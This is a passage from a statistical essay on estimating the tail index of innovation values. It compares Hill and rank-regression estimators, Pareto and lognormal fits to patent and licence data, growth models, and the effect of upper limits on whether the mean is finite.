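Having many observations above the threshold does not help if the threshold is wrong. For the German patents, the slope over all 772 cases is 0.42, with an interval from 0.38 to 0.46. This interval is much narrower than the one for the top tenth, but the estimate is less than half as large.

A high threshold leaves few cases, so the estimate varies widely from sample to sample. A low threshold includes cases that do not belong to the tail, which biases the estimate however large the sample is. Because most of these plots bend downwards, the bias lowers the estimated index and makes an infinite mean look more likely than it is.

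Setting the threshold too low can bias the estimate heavily. Santos and Cajueiro simulated a distribution that is exponential below 50 and Pareto with an index of 1 above it. If an analyst sets the threshold at 5, only 28% of the cases above it belong to the Pareto part. Applying their formula shows that the Hill estimate then approaches about 0.54 as the sample grows, roughly half the true index.

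In Santos and Cajueiro's simulations, setting the threshold too low affected rank regression less than the Hill estimator. They show that, apart from a small-sample adjustment, the Hill estimator is equivalent to a rank regression that gives extra weight to the smallest values in the tail. With 10,000 cases, the smallest fifth receive about 90% of the weight. If the threshold is too low, these are the cases that do not belong in the tail. The Hill estimator is therefore better when the tail is certainly Pareto, but rank regression is often safer otherwise. Santos and Cajueiro recommend using both. A large gap between the two estimates would suggest that the threshold is too low, although in small samples it could also be due to chance.

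Scherer and colleagues aimed to use the most valuable quarter of each data set as the tail. In *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, Belzile and Davison (2026) review more than 40 ways to set a threshold. They reject fixed shares like this one because the best share shrinks as the sample grows. Under one common assumption about how quickly a distribution approaches its Pareto tail, the best number of tail cases grows in proportion to the sample size raised to the power 2/3. A sample eight times as large should then have four times as many cases in its tail, which is half the share of the sample.

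The tail for the six universities is broad, containing between 44% and 57% of the licences, depending on the year. If the universities' plot continues to bend above the tail's threshold, the true index is higher than the published 0.61 to 0.65. The index would have to rise by about half to reach one, which is possible, since the German slope doubled between the full sample and the top tenth. Harvard's slope of 0.71 for its top quarter suggests a smaller change, though it is based on few cases.

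Chen and Wang mention a rule of thumb that puts between 1% and 5% of the sample in the tail. Belzile and Davison suggest at least 20 cases in the tail for a reliable fit. A sample needs at least 400 cases to meet both conditions. The samples of German patents, Horsley-Keogh start-ups and university licences from 1992 to 1994 are large enough, but those of Harvard licences, public offerings and both groups of drugs are far too small.

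### Hill plots and automatic methods

A Hill plot shows the Hill estimate for every possible tail count, so the analyst can look for a range where it stays roughly constant. In Chen and Wang's example of wildfire-fighting costs in Alberta, Canada, the plot levels off at about the top 5% of fires and gives an index of 0.85.

Often there is no stable range. For the ten invented licences, using the next value down as the threshold each time, the estimates for one to nine tail cases are 1.09, 0.80, 0.80, 0.64, 0.76, 0.67, 0.72, 0.62 and 0.65. An analyst could report 0.80 by using three cases or 0.62 by using eight. Belzile and Davison call the choice of a stable range notoriously difficult, because the curve of estimates moves much like a random walk. Neighbouring estimates also share nearly all their data, so a flat stretch may only reflect that overlap.

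Automatic methods choose the threshold by a rule instead of by eye. One popular rule fits a Pareto distribution above each candidate threshold and picks the threshold where the fitted and observed distributions are closest. According to Belzile and Davison, this rule tends to set the threshold too high. Another rule draws many smaller random samples from the data, finds the number of tail observations at which the Hill estimates differ least from an initial estimate, and scales that number up to the full sample.

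Methods for choosing the threshold can disagree widely. Belzile and Davison applied 21 methods designed for Pareto-like tails to 3,311 daily rainfall totals from the Italian city of Padua. Depending on the method, the tail contained between 1 and 665 days, and the estimated tail index ranged from about 2 to 5. No method was best throughout their simulations. Belzile and Davison doubt that a "correct threshold" exists, because most distributions change gradually from their main body to their tail.

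They also found that one standard method, which fits a more flexible version of the Pareto distribution by maximum likelihood, performs worse when the tail index is two or less. They add that such heavy tails are rare in applications, but every innovation estimate in the table is below two.

An interval such as 0.60 to 1.14 takes the threshold as given, so it leaves out the uncertainty from choosing one. Perhaps for this reason, some researchers have drawn only weak conclusions. In an early version of *The size distribution of innovations revisited*, the paper on which Chen and Wang rely, Silverberg and Verspagen applied the statistics of extremes to patent citations and to patent values reported by owners in the Netherlands and the UK. They concluded that the second moment, and possibly the first, may not exist.

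### Checking the tail when the mean may be infinite

Analysts often check a threshold with a mean-excess plot. For each value v, it shows the average amount by which the cases above v exceed v. For a Pareto tail with α above one, this average is v/(α-1), so the plot should rise in a straight line above the right threshold.

If α is at or below one, the true mean excess is infinite at every v. The plot still shows a curve, but the few largest cases mostly determine it. Above $100,000, the mean excess of the ten licences is $873,000, and it would be $5.4 million if the top licence were worth ten times as much. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (Klar, 2024) cites a proof that the curve stays random however large the sample becomes. An analyst therefore needs to know that the mean is finite before using the plot, and whether it is finite for innovations is unsettled.

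Klar proposes a different plot. It averages, over all pairs of cases above v, the difference between the two values divided by their sum. For licences worth $5 million and $2 million, this ratio is 3/7, or 0.43. The ratio always lies between zero and one, so its mean exists for every distribution. If the tail is Pareto, the plot is flat, and its height depends only on α: 0.57 for an index of 0.5, 0.39 for 1, and 0.23 for 2. A flat line above 0.39 therefore points to an infinite mean.

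Klar tested the plot on 40 losses from wind storms, which Chen and Wang include among their examples with an index of around 0.7. Earlier studies had found no evidence against a Pareto distribution and had estimated indices between 0.61 and 0.79. Klar's plot falls instead of staying flat, from 0.45 for all 40 losses to 0.33 for the 15 largest and 0.16 for the 10 largest. These values would correspond to indices of 0.79, 1.26 and 2.89. The last two come from very few losses, but the steady fall suggests that the low index describes the smaller losses and not the tail. The German patents show the same pattern, with a slope that steepens as the threshold rises.

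The plot cannot make up for a small sample, because an index of 0.9 corresponds to a height of 0.41, barely above the 0.39 for an index of one. The plot also requires individual values, so analysts cannot use it on data available only as counts in broad ranges.

### How many cases would separate 0.9 from one

Suppose a researcher estimates an index of 0.9 and wants a 95% confidence interval that excludes one. With the Hill estimator, 1.96 × 0.9/√k must be less than 0.1, so k, the number of cases in the tail, must be at least 312. With rank regression, it must be at least 623.

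These numbers assume that the estimate is 0.9. If the true index is 0.9, about half of all samples will give a higher estimate, and many of their confidence intervals will include 1. For the interval to have an 80% chance of excluding 1, the tail must contain about 700 innovations with the Hill estimator and 1,400 with rank regression. If only the top 5% of innovations are in the tail, the full sample must contain about 14,000 for the Hill estimator and 28,000 for rank regression.

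None of Scherer and colleagues' data sets is anywhere near that size. The venture-capital collections with more than 26,000 cases come closer, but no one has yet used them to formally estimate the tail index for final returns.

A much lower index is easier to distinguish from one. For an estimate of 0.65, 14 cases are enough with the Hill estimator and 27 with rank regression. The university licences provide more than enough cases, so researchers could raise the threshold. The top tenth of the 1994 licences would contain 41 cases. If the slope there were still 0.65, the interval would run from 0.37 to 0.93 and still exclude a finite mean. If the slope rose to 0.87, as in the top tenth of the German patents, the interval would run from 0.49 to 1.25, and the licences would no longer provide clear evidence of an infinite mean.

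## Whether the tail is Pareto or lognormal

A tail index below one implies an infinite mean only if the Pareto form continues beyond the largest value in the sample. A lognormal tail keeps getting steeper on a log-log plot, and the distribution has a finite mean even if every measurable slope is shallower than -1. Researchers have disagreed since the 1990s about which distribution describes the value of innovations.

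### The published tests

Scherer's view shifted. In a 1996 working-paper version of his 1998 article, he examined university royalties, drug profits and two samples of start-ups, and found a distribution "closer to log normality than Paretian". For the published article, he added a third sample of start-ups and early results from the German patent survey, and reported a mixture of lognormal and Pareto. In 2000, he and his co-authors again preferred the lognormal.

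Harhoff, Scherer and Vopel (1997), in *Exploring the Tail of Patented Invention Value Distributions*, made a more formal comparison using German patents from 1977. They fitted a two-parameter lognormal, a one-parameter Pareto and a three-parameter Singh-Maddala distribution, and compared them on graphs and by maximum likelihood, which finds the parameters that make the observed values most probable. The lognormal fitted best.

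The Singh-Maddala distribution makes this result more interesting than a contest between a curve and a straight line. Its survival function is

P(X > x) = [1 + (x/b)^a]^(-q).

When x is much larger than b, this is close to (x/b)^(-aq), a Pareto tail with index aq. For smaller values of x, the curve can bend. The lognormal fitted better than this combination of a bent body and a Pareto tail.

But maximum likelihood weights every patent equally, and very few patents are in the far tail. *Patent Citations, the Value of Innovations and Technological Trajectories* (Sanditov, 2005) reports that the comparison covered patents worth more than DM 23,000. That is not much more than the DM 16,075 in fees that each owner had paid, so patents of ordinary value probably determined the result. *Private and social functions of patents* (Gambardella, 2023) notes that five patents worth more than DM 50 million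 each accounted for 54% of the value of the German sample. Those five largely determine the average, but they have little influence on which distribution best fits several hundred patents.

Silverberg and Verspagen disputed the result on these grounds. According to Sanditov, they applied extreme value theory to several sets of innovation values and found that a Pareto distribution fits the tail better than a lognormal once its lower bound is set correctly. Both findings could be right, since a lognormal might describe most patents above DM 23,000 while a Pareto describes the few above some much higher value. But a higher bound leaves a shorter range of data, and over a short range a lognormal plot is nearly straight, like a Pareto plot.

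Another result in favour of the lognormal comes from renewal decisions. *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements*, a guide for people who license and sell patents, summarises a 1998 study by Schankerman of nearly all the patents applied for in France between 1969 and 1982. The guide reports that the lognormal fitted better than the other distributions he tried in all four fields he studied: pharmaceuticals, chemicals, mechanical engineering and electronics. But an owner who pays a renewal fee reveals only that the patent is worth at least that much. Renewals cannot distinguish a patent worth ten times the highest fee from one worth ten thousand times as much, so Schankerman's upper tail is an extrapolation from patents of low value.

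### How a lognormal can give an index below one

The following example is an illustration and comes from none of the published studies. Suppose that patent values are exactly lognormal and that the mean is ten times the median, about the ratio reported in *The Value of European Patents*. In a lognormal this ratio is e^(σ²/2), so

σ = √(2 ln 10) = 2.15.

The mean is finite, but a small number of patents contribute much of it. When each patent is weighted by its value, the logarithms are still normally distributed with the same σ, but their centre rises by σ². Here σ² = 2 ln 10 = ln 100, so the new centre corresponds to 100 times the median value. Patents worth more than this therefore hold half of the total value. This threshold is 2.15 standard deviations above the unweighted centre, so only 1.6% of patents exceed it.

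Now suppose that an analyst takes the top share p of these patents and treats it as a Pareto tail. If the threshold is z standard deviations above the centre and φ is the normal density, the average log distance above it, whose inverse is the Hill estimate, is

σ × [φ(z)/p - z].

For the top half, z is zero and the average is 2.15 × 0.80 = 1.71, so the estimate is 0.58. The table gives the results for other tails and the slopes that rank regression would produce. All figures are for very large samples, so they contain no sampling error.

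| Tail | Threshold, in medians | Hill estimate | Rank-regression estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 1 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Top quarter | 4.3 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Top tenth | 16 | 0.98 | 1.12 |
| Top hundredth | 147 | 1.4 | 1.5 |

An analyst who used the top quarter would conclude with whichever method that the mean is infinite. More data would make matters worse, because the confidence interval would shrink around 0.78 or 0.93. Rank regression gives higher estimates because it puts more weight on the largest values, where the plot is steeper.

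Scherer and colleagues used rank regression, so their slopes should be compared with the last column. For the top quarter of the Harvard licences they found 0.71, with an approximate interval from 0.35 to 1.07, which includes the lognormal's 0.93. For the top tenth of the German patents they found 0.87, with an interval that just reaches the lognormal's 1.12. The 1994 university licences have a slope of 0.65 over a tail of 57%, compared with the 0.70 this lognormal would give. A lognormal has a finite mean, so even the university licences, the clearest case of an index below one, are compatible with a finite mean. Only the US-origin patents, at 0.43, are far below every value in the column, and their highest values were guesses.

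The top tenth of the patents in the example account for 81% of the total value, close to the shares for the Harvard licences and the US-origin patents. Extreme concentration therefore does not require an infinite mean either.

### The European patent survey

The ratio of ten is a rounded figure. Gambardella gives a mean of 3.14 million euros and a median of 397,000, a ratio of 7.9. The corresponding σ is 2.03, which would raise every estimate in the table by about 6%. He explains that the researchers took the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms of the survey answers, assumed a lognormal distribution, and calculated the mean, median and mode from it. The published mean is therefore not an average of the answers. It is finite by assumption, and its ratio to the median is not evidence for a lognormal.

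The inventors' answers are more informative. The survey covered 9,017 European patents with priority dates (dates of first filing) from 1993 to 1997, and inventors valued most of them. Each inventor estimated the lowest price at which the owner would have sold the patent on the day it was granted, given everything the inventor had since learned about it. They chose from ten ranges, up to "more than 300 million euros". The table compares the shares of patents in these ranges, as reported in *The Value of European Patents*, with those calculated from the lognormal implied by the published mean and median and from a Pareto tail with an index of 0.67 that starts at 3 million euros.

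| Value above | Survey | Lognormal | Pareto, α = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €3 million | 16.8% | 16.0% | 16.8% |
| €10 million | 7.2% | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| €30 million | 3.5% | 1.7% | 3.6% |
| €100 million | 1.5% | 0.33% | 1.6% |
| €300 million | 0.77% | 0.06% | 0.77% |

A Pareto tail fits much better than a lognormal one. Between 3 million and 300 million euros, the slope stays between 0.63 and 0.70 and shows no sign of steepening, as a lognormal's would. Inventors valued about 60 patents at more than 300 million euros, while the lognormal predicts about five. A lognormal also has a single σ, but the shares imply a σ of about 1.9 between 30,000 and 3 million euros and about 3.2 between 3 million and 300 million.

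A later survey shows a similar tail. Gambardella (2021), in *The functions of patents in our societies*, reports 15,311 answers about patent applications from 2003 to 2005 in Europe, Israel, Japan and the United States. Here inventors valued the whole set of technically connected patents behind an invention. They valued 21% of the sets at more than 3 million euros and 1.8% at more than 300 million, which gives an average slope of 0.53. The slope rises from 0.48 to 0.58 over this range but remains far below one. A lognormal with the published mean and median would put only 0.5% of the sets above 300 million euros.

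Mixing industries explains little of this gap, although it can make a tail heavier than that of any single lognormal. Gambardella gives separate means and medians for six groups of industries. Chemicals, which include pharmaceuticals, have the heaviest tail, but the lognormal for that group would put only 1.4% of its sets above 300 million euros, which is less than the actual share for all industries together.

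The two surveys are the strongest evidence in this literature for a Pareto tail with an index below one. They have far more cases than the older data sets, and the slope stays low over a hundredfold range of values. Their main weakness is that a few careless or boastful answers could produce the same pattern. If 0.7% of inventors wrongly chose the highest range, the true share above 300 million euros would be close to the lognormal prediction. But the excess over the lognormal begins at about 10 million euros, so misplaced answers would also have to be common in the ranges just below the highest.

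Some of the highest answers look implausible. In the earlier survey, inventors also valued the group of related patents that included their own, and 1.8% of them chose "more than 3 billion euros". Gambardella reports that managers and inventors gave similar values for a subsample of patents, but this agreement supports the typical answers more than the extreme ones.

The earlier survey also deliberately oversampled patents that others had cited or formally opposed. These tend to be valuable, so the sample is more skewed than patents in general. If the survey overrepresented all very valuable patents by about the same factor, it would have raised the whole tail without changing its slope. Neither survey can show how values are distributed above 300 million euros, which determines whether a mean exists.

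### Random growth

A lognormal arises naturally if values grow by random percentages. Let an innovation start with value V₀ and multiply it each month by a random factor ε. After T months its value is

V = V₀ × ε₁ × ε₂ × ... × ε_T,

so its logarithm is ln V₀ plus a sum of T random terms. If the factors are independent and have similar distributions, the central limit theorem makes that sum approximately normal when T is large, and V is approximately lognormal. Economists call this Gibrat's law, after Robert Gibrat, who proposed it in 1931. The spread of the logarithms grows in proportion to √T, so the values become more unequal with age, but their mean is finite at every age.

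Scherer and colleagues tested this process on their sample of companies that had gone public. Monthly changes in the companies' share prices had an average standard deviation of 18.6%. The researchers simulated 100 companies with the same monthly variation and average growth of 1.03% a month, and fitted a slope to the most valuable 25 every two simulated years. The last column below, calculated separately, gives the slope that rank regression would find in the top quarter of a very large sample from the corresponding lognormal.

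| Age | Simulated tail slope | Slope expected from the lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.29 | 2.13 |
| 4 years | 1.23 | 1.51 |
| 6 years | 1.07 | 1.23 |
| 8 years | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| 10 years | 1.00 | 0.95 |

After ten years, a $1,000 investment has an expected value of about $3,400, but the tail slope has fallen to the level at which a Pareto distribution would have no mean. σ is about 2.1 by then, nearly the same as in the European patent example.

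In the real sample, the slope for the top 13 companies fell from 1.25 in 1987 to 0.72 in 1995, a factor of 1.7. The companies were on average about three years past their public offering in 1987 and eleven in 1995. Under Gibrat's law, the slope should be proportional to one over the square root of age, so it should have fallen by a factor of about 1.9. Thirteen companies are too few to establish the decline on their own, but its size is about right for random growth, whereas a fixed Pareto tail should have the same slope at every age.

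Scherer and colleagues also looked at the shape of the whole distribution. If values are lognormal, their logarithms have a skewness of 0 and a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of 3. If the whole sample were Pareto, the logarithms would be exponential, with a skewness of 2 and a kurtosis of 9. For the 53 companies in 1995, they found a skewness of -0.03 and a kurtosis of 3.09. These values rule out a Pareto distribution for the whole sample, but not a Pareto tail among the top few companies, which have too little influence on the two measures.

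Gibrat's law explains patents less well, because it requires random changes that are large or numerous, and a research project may go through only a few stages. In an older study of industrial research, an average of 57% of projects reached their technical goals, 65% of those went to market, and 74% of those marketed earned an adequate return. Scherer and colleagues simulated profits as the product of three random factors with these averages and got a tail slope of 4.33, far steeper than in any real data set.

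Scherer and colleagues then built a more detailed model of an innovation race. Companies compete for a profit of random size, enter the market at random times, divide the profit according to their order of entry and eventually lose it to a newer technology. In 40 versions of this model, the tail slope was never below 1.10. The slopes were lowest when the available profits were highly unequal and the number of competitors did not depend on the size of the profit. These lowest slopes are close to the figures for drugs, but they acknowledged that the model did not reproduce the extremes they had found for patents.

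A small change to random growth can produce a Pareto tail instead. Suppose that an innovation starts with a value of 1 and grows at a steady rate g, but has a constant chance λ per year of ceasing to grow, perhaps because a rival product replaces it. It reaches the value x only if it grows for ln(x)/g years, and the probability of that is

P(V > x) = e^(-λ ln(x)/g) = x^(-λ/g).

The tail index is λ/g, the stopping rate divided by the growth rate, so it is below one whenever growth is faster than stopping. With growth of 20% a year and a stopping rate of 10%, it is 0.5. This mechanism works only if growth periods vary widely. The German patents all date from one year and all lasted the full term, but a single year's university royalties come from licences of many ages. This may be one reason the universities' tail is so heavy. The formula cannot hold for arbitrarily large values, because at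 20% a year a thousandfold increase takes about 35 years, longer than a patent lasts.

### Cumulative advantage

In models of cumulative advantage, success makes further success more likely. These models can produce a power law, but not necessarily one with an infinite mean. For example, the process that O'Neale and Hendy simulated for patent counts always has a tail index above one.

Sanditov modeled the value of individual patents. He argued that engineers tend to build on designs that have already worked, so a useful invention attracts further inventions that make it more useful. In his model, each new citation goes to one of a fixed set of patents, with probability proportional to v₀ + c^b, where c is the number of citations the patent already has and the constant v₀ gives uncited patents a chance. If b = 1, the tail is exponential, which is too thin to match the data. If b is above one,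 highly cited patents gain more than proportionally, and one patent would eventually receive almost every new citation. Before that happens, the distribution has a long, heavy tail.

Sanditov fitted the model to the 341,365 citations that 50,263 American patents from 1989 received over the next ten years. The best-fitting value of b was 1.26, and a similar fit to European patents gave 1.3. The simulated distributions matched the real ones closely except at the very top. The tail index for citations, estimated from Hill plots, was between 3 and 4, so the mean and variance are finite.

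Values could have a heavier tail than citations. If value is proportional to c^b, where c is the number of citations, the tail index for value is the index for citations divided by b. With Sanditov's b of 1.26, the index for value is between about 2.4 and 3.2. It would fall to one only if value rose with at least the cube of the number of citations. Citations are also a poor guide to value. *The Value of European Patents* found that citations and three other common indicators together explain only 2.7% of the variance in patent values. The heavy tail of citations therefore gives little support to an infinite mean for values.

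The companies that went public also show little sign of cumulative advantage. Scherer and colleagues checked whether share prices that rose in a company's first three years tended to keep rising, after allowing for the market as a whole. Only six of 53 companies showed a significant continuation. They considered Microsoft an exception because its early selection by IBM gave it a lasting advantage.

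### Whether costs and interactions explain the bend

The plots of Scherer and colleagues bend downwards, as lognormal plots do. But a plot of Pareto data can also bend if something distorts the smaller values, and researchers have suggested two such distortions.

Sornette suggested that subtracting fixed costs bends the plot. This explanation does not apply to the drug data, where profits are a constant percentage of sales. It also does not apply to university royalties, whose plot bends too even though no one subtracted production costs from them.

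Where fixed costs matter, they make the measured slope too shallow, which weakens the case for an infinite mean. A slope of 0.87 measured where profits are three times the fixed cost would imply a true tail index of 1.16.

Scherer and colleagues themselves suggested the other distortion, interactions between patents. A patent may be worth more because its owner holds a complementary one, or less because another patent offers a substitute. They drew three sets of 200 values from a Pareto distribution with an index of 0.5, arranged each set in random order, and added to each value a random multiple of its two neighbours. The multiples averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.33. The resulting plots were clearly bent. A very valuable patent greatly changes the value of a much less valuable neighbour but is hardly affected by it. When they allowed only positive interactions, the bend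 was slight.

The simulation shows that a plot can bend even when the tail is Pareto, but not that the tail becomes steeper than that of the original distribution. Adding multiples of Pareto values with the same index leaves the index of the far tail unchanged, so the top of the simulated plot should still have a slope near 0.5 in a large sample. If interactions caused the bend in the German patents, their tail index would be closer to the 0.87 of the top tenth than to the 0.42 of the whole sample.

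The European survey allows a rough check of whether interactions between related patents caused most of the bend. If they did, the bend should largely disappear when inventors value each related group as a whole, but it does not. In the answers reported in *The Value of European Patents*, the slope for groups rises from 0.13 between 300,000 and 1 million euros to 0.49 between 10 million and 30 million. From 30 million euros to the last boundary at 3 billion, it varies between 0.48 and 0.62 without a clear trend. Interactions within groups therefore cannot explain most of the bend among the less valuable patents, but the upper tail again looks more like a Pareto than a lognormal if the inventors' highest valuations are roughly right.

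## Upper limits, truncation and missing cases

The straight line that fits the European survey answers cannot continue indefinitely, because nobody could pay more for a patent than the whole world produces. Any quantity with a largest possible value has a finite mean. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, make this objection to infinite-mean models in general. Their examples include company sales, which cannot exceed a country's entire output.

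Chen and Wang accept that the financial world is finite, but answer that infinite-mean models often fit the data better than the alternatives. They cite the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot, who argued that an infinite moment is not improper, because sample averages need not settle as the sample grows. He had shown in *The variation of certain speculative prices* (1963) that the average squared daily change in the price of cotton kept moving erratically, even though the series was enormous by the standards of economics. A model with infinite variance describes that behaviour, whatever the upper limit on price changes. By the same reasoning, an infinite-mean model can describe any sample too small to come near the limit.

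This answer works for samples but not for all the patents in the world. If the European line continued indefinitely with its index of 0.67, about one patent in 140,000 would be worth more than €10 trillion, roughly a tenth of the world's annual output. The world's patent offices together grant more than 140,000 patents every year, so the line must bend or stop well before it reaches the size of the world economy, and the true mean depends on where that happens.

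### The mean under an upper limit

The simplest model with a limit is the upper-truncated Pareto distribution. It keeps the Pareto form up to a largest value T and removes everything above:

P(X > x) = m^α × (x^(-α) - T^(-α)) / (1 - (m/T)^α), for x between m and T.

The denominator rescales the remaining cases so that their shares add up to one. The mean comes from the same integral as for the ordinary Pareto distribution, now stopped at T:

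mean = α m^α × (T^(1-α) - m^(1-α)) / [(1-α) × (1 - (m/T)^α)].

If α is below one and T is very far above m, this is approximately

α/(1-α) × m^α × T^(1-α).

Raising T tenfold then multiplies the mean by 10^(1-α), which is 2.24 for an index of 0.65 and 1.35 for 0.87. These factors are minimums, because the mean rises faster when T is closer to m and the term m^(1-α) still matters. The table gives exact values for the indices of the university licences, the German patents and the drugs of the 1970s.

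| Largest possible value T | Mean, α = 0.65 | Mean, α = 0.87 | Mean, α = 1.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000m | 19m | 9.8m | 4.3m |
| 10,000m | 45m | 15.5m | 4.8m |
| 100,000m | 103m | 23m | 5.1m |
| 1,000,000m | 232m | 34m | 5.3m |
| No limit | infinite | infinite | 5.5m |

An upper limit guarantees a finite mean, but when the tail index is below one, the size of that mean depends heavily on where the limit is set. An analyst can ignore the limit if the index is 1.22, but at 0.65, raising it from a thousand to a million times the minimum value multiplies the mean by 12.

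The estimated mean value of the European patents depends heavily on the upper limit. Suppose the tail above €3 million has an index of 0.67. Patents in the tail then add about €9 million to the average value of a patent if the tail ends at €3 billion, and about €310 million if it ends at €100 trillion. The published mean, which assumes a lognormal distribution, is about €3 million. No one knows the right limit. An analyst might choose a year of world output or one industry's sales over the life of a patent, and these differ enormously. Chen and Wang warn that putting bounds on an infinite-mean model can give varying or even misleading results.

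### The shadow mean

A truncated distribution has a cliff at T, with cases just below it and none above. Taleb and Cirillo object to this and propose a smoother method. In the notation used here, they replace each value X by

Z = m - T × ln[(T - X)/(T - m)].

With m = 1 and T = 1,000, a value of 10 becomes 10.05, a value of 500 becomes 693, and a value of 900 becomes 2,303. The transformation barely changes values far below the limit but stretches those near it, so Z has no upper limit. The analyst then fits a power-law tail to Z. Even if its index is below one, converting the fitted distribution back gives a finite mean for X. Taleb and Cirillo call this the "shadow mean" because it is not directly visible in the data.

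For a Pareto tail with α below one and a very high limit, their formula reduces to

Γ(1-α) × m^α × T^(1-α),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractions. Only the first factor differs from the truncated case. With an index of 0.65 and T = 10,000m, the shadow mean is 62m, compared with 45m under truncation. A third option is a cap, which counts every value above T as exactly T, and it gives 70m. Taleb and Cirillo write that truncation produces a higher mean than their method, but if the index is the same, the formulas give the opposite order.

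The choice of T matters much more than the choice between the three methods, because all three means grow in proportion to T^(1-α). The shadow mean is most useful when the limit is known. Cirillo and Taleb's *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) applied it to pandemic deaths, which cannot exceed the world's population, but the value of innovations has no comparably firm limit.

### Estimating the index under a limit

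A limit also distorts the estimate of α. Because the largest cases are absent, the average log distance above a threshold u is shorter than it would be in an unlimited tail:

average log distance = 1/α - ln(T/u) / [(T/u)^α - 1].

The Hill estimator is one over this average, so it comes out too high. Aban, Meerschaert and Panorska (2006) correct it in *Parameter Estimation for the Truncated Pareto Distribution* by using the largest observed value as T and solving the equation for α. They prove that the corrected estimate is always below the Hill estimate. For the ten invented licences, T is $5 million and the average log distance is 1.47, which gives a corrected index of 0.39, compared with a Hill estimate of 0.68.

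Allowing for an upper limit T makes the mean finite, even though it pushes the estimated index α further below one. With a limit, α no longer determines whether the mean exists and only describes how quickly cases become rarer well below T. Aban and colleagues give an example with 2,618 measurements of how easily water passes through the ground at a site in Mississippi. For the 300 largest differences between measurements, the Hill estimate is 1.15 and the estimate corrected for the limit is 0.94. An analyst who overlooked the limit would conclude from the first figure that the mean is finite and from the second that it is infinite, but the limit makes it finite in both cases.

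Correcting for truncation can change the tail index estimate substantially. Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Gomes (2015), in *Tail fitting for truncated and non-truncated Pareto-type distributions*, examined 124 earthquakes that each killed at least 1,000 people between 1900 and 2011. For the 21 deadliest, the correction lowered the estimated index from 0.90 to 0.43. They estimated the upper limit at around 400,000 deaths.

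Aban and colleagues tested their estimator on 1,000 simulated samples of 100 cases each, with a true index of 0.8 and an upper limit at ten times the minimum. Their estimator performed well, but the Hill estimator was far off. The equation above implies that the Hill estimate approaches 1.22 in large samples. Rank regression does worse, at about 1.54.

An estimated index above one can therefore come from a tail whose underlying index is below one. Scherer and colleagues found indices of 1.22 and 1.36 for drugs, and this could be the reason, since the number of patients limits the sales of any drug. But a lognormal distribution would also give such estimates, and the samples are too small to distinguish the two explanations.

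The correction also makes the estimate less precise. By Aban and colleagues' variance formula, if the index is 0.8 and the upper limit is ten times the threshold, matching the precision of an estimate from an unlimited tail takes about four times as many tail cases. If the index is 0.87 and the limit is a thousand times the threshold, it takes only about 10% more.

### Testing for a limit

Aban and colleagues' test starts from the number of cases expected above the largest observed value if the Pareto tail has no upper limit. For k cases above the threshold u, that number is k × (u/largest value)^α, where α is the Hill estimate. For the ten licences, it is 10 × (1/50)^0.68 = 0.70. The chance of seeing no such case is e^(-0.70), or 50%, so the licences show no sign of a limit. For the 100 largest daily price changes of Amazon shares between 1998 and mid-2003, the chance is about 0.7%, which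 is strong evidence against an unlimited Pareto tail.

Beirlant and his co-authors also adjust the usual log-log plot, on which a truncated Pareto tail bends downwards near T. They add a constant D, which is zero in the ordinary plot, to each case's share of the ranks before taking the logarithm. The bend disappears when D equals the odds that a case from the unlimited distribution would exceed T. If the right D produces a straight line, a truncated Pareto distribution fits, and the slope is -α.

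They also propose a second test for a limit low enough to change the visible shape of the tail. They simulated 1,000 samples of 400 cases from each of several distributions, setting the limit to remove either the top 10% or the top 1% of the unlimited distribution. Both tests clearly detected the lower limit. For the higher limit, Aban and colleagues' test rejected an unlimited tail more clearly, while the new test often indicated that the limit was too remote to matter.

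Neither test can establish that a limit exists, because some distributions without one also have fewer extreme values than a Pareto tail. If we treat the top quarter of 1,000 cases from the lognormal with σ = 2.15 as the tail, the Hill estimate is about 0.78. A Pareto tail with that index would produce, on average, between three and four cases above the lognormal sample's typical largest value. The chance of it producing none is about 3%, so the test would usually reject an unlimited Pareto, although the lognormal has no upper limit. Aban and colleagues say that a rejection needs a graphical check. But the constant D can straighten many kinds of bend in the plot, so a straight plot is only moderate evidence for truncation.

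The correction is also unreliable if the tail is not Pareto. Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Reynkens (2018), in *Fitting tails affected by truncation*, simulated 1,000 samples of 500 cases from each of four distributions, including the lognormal. Every estimator they tried had a large bias for lognormal data, with or without truncation.

The downward bends in Scherer and colleagues' plots therefore have two possible explanations, with opposite implications for the choice of threshold. If the values are lognormal, the slope keeps steepening, and a higher threshold describes the far tail better. If the values are Pareto with an upper limit T, the slope steepens only because of the limit, and raising the threshold towards T makes the estimate worse. The German patents, whose slope rises from 0.42 to 0.87, could in principle fit either explanation. One of them was worth about a billion marks, so any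 limit must be at least that high.

### When a limit matters to a sample

Whether a sample behaves as if its tail were unlimited depends on both its size n and the upper limit T. In *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world*, Chakrabarty and Samorodnitsky (2010) let n and T grow together and classify the truncation by n × P(X > T), the average number of cases that would exceed T if there were no limit. If this number shrinks to zero, the truncation is "soft", and totals vary from sample to sample as they would with an unlimited heavy tail. If it grows without bound, the truncation is "hard", and the variation of totals around their expected value approaches a normal distribution. In an intermediate regime, the number settles at some positive value.

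For a Pareto tail with index α above a threshold u, one case in (T/u)^α would exceed a limit T. If T is a thousand times the threshold, that is one tail case in 89 for an index of 0.65 and one in 407 for 0.87. If T is a million times the threshold, it is one in about 7,900 and one in about 166,000. The 1994 university licences have 233 cases in the tail and an index of 0.65. Two or three of them would have exceeded the lower limit, so that limit would affect the total. The expected number above the higher limit is 0.03, so the licences would behave as if there were no limit.

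The same limit can therefore be soft for one university, where Mandelbrot's argument holds, and hard for a whole country, where the objection that the world is finite matters in practice.

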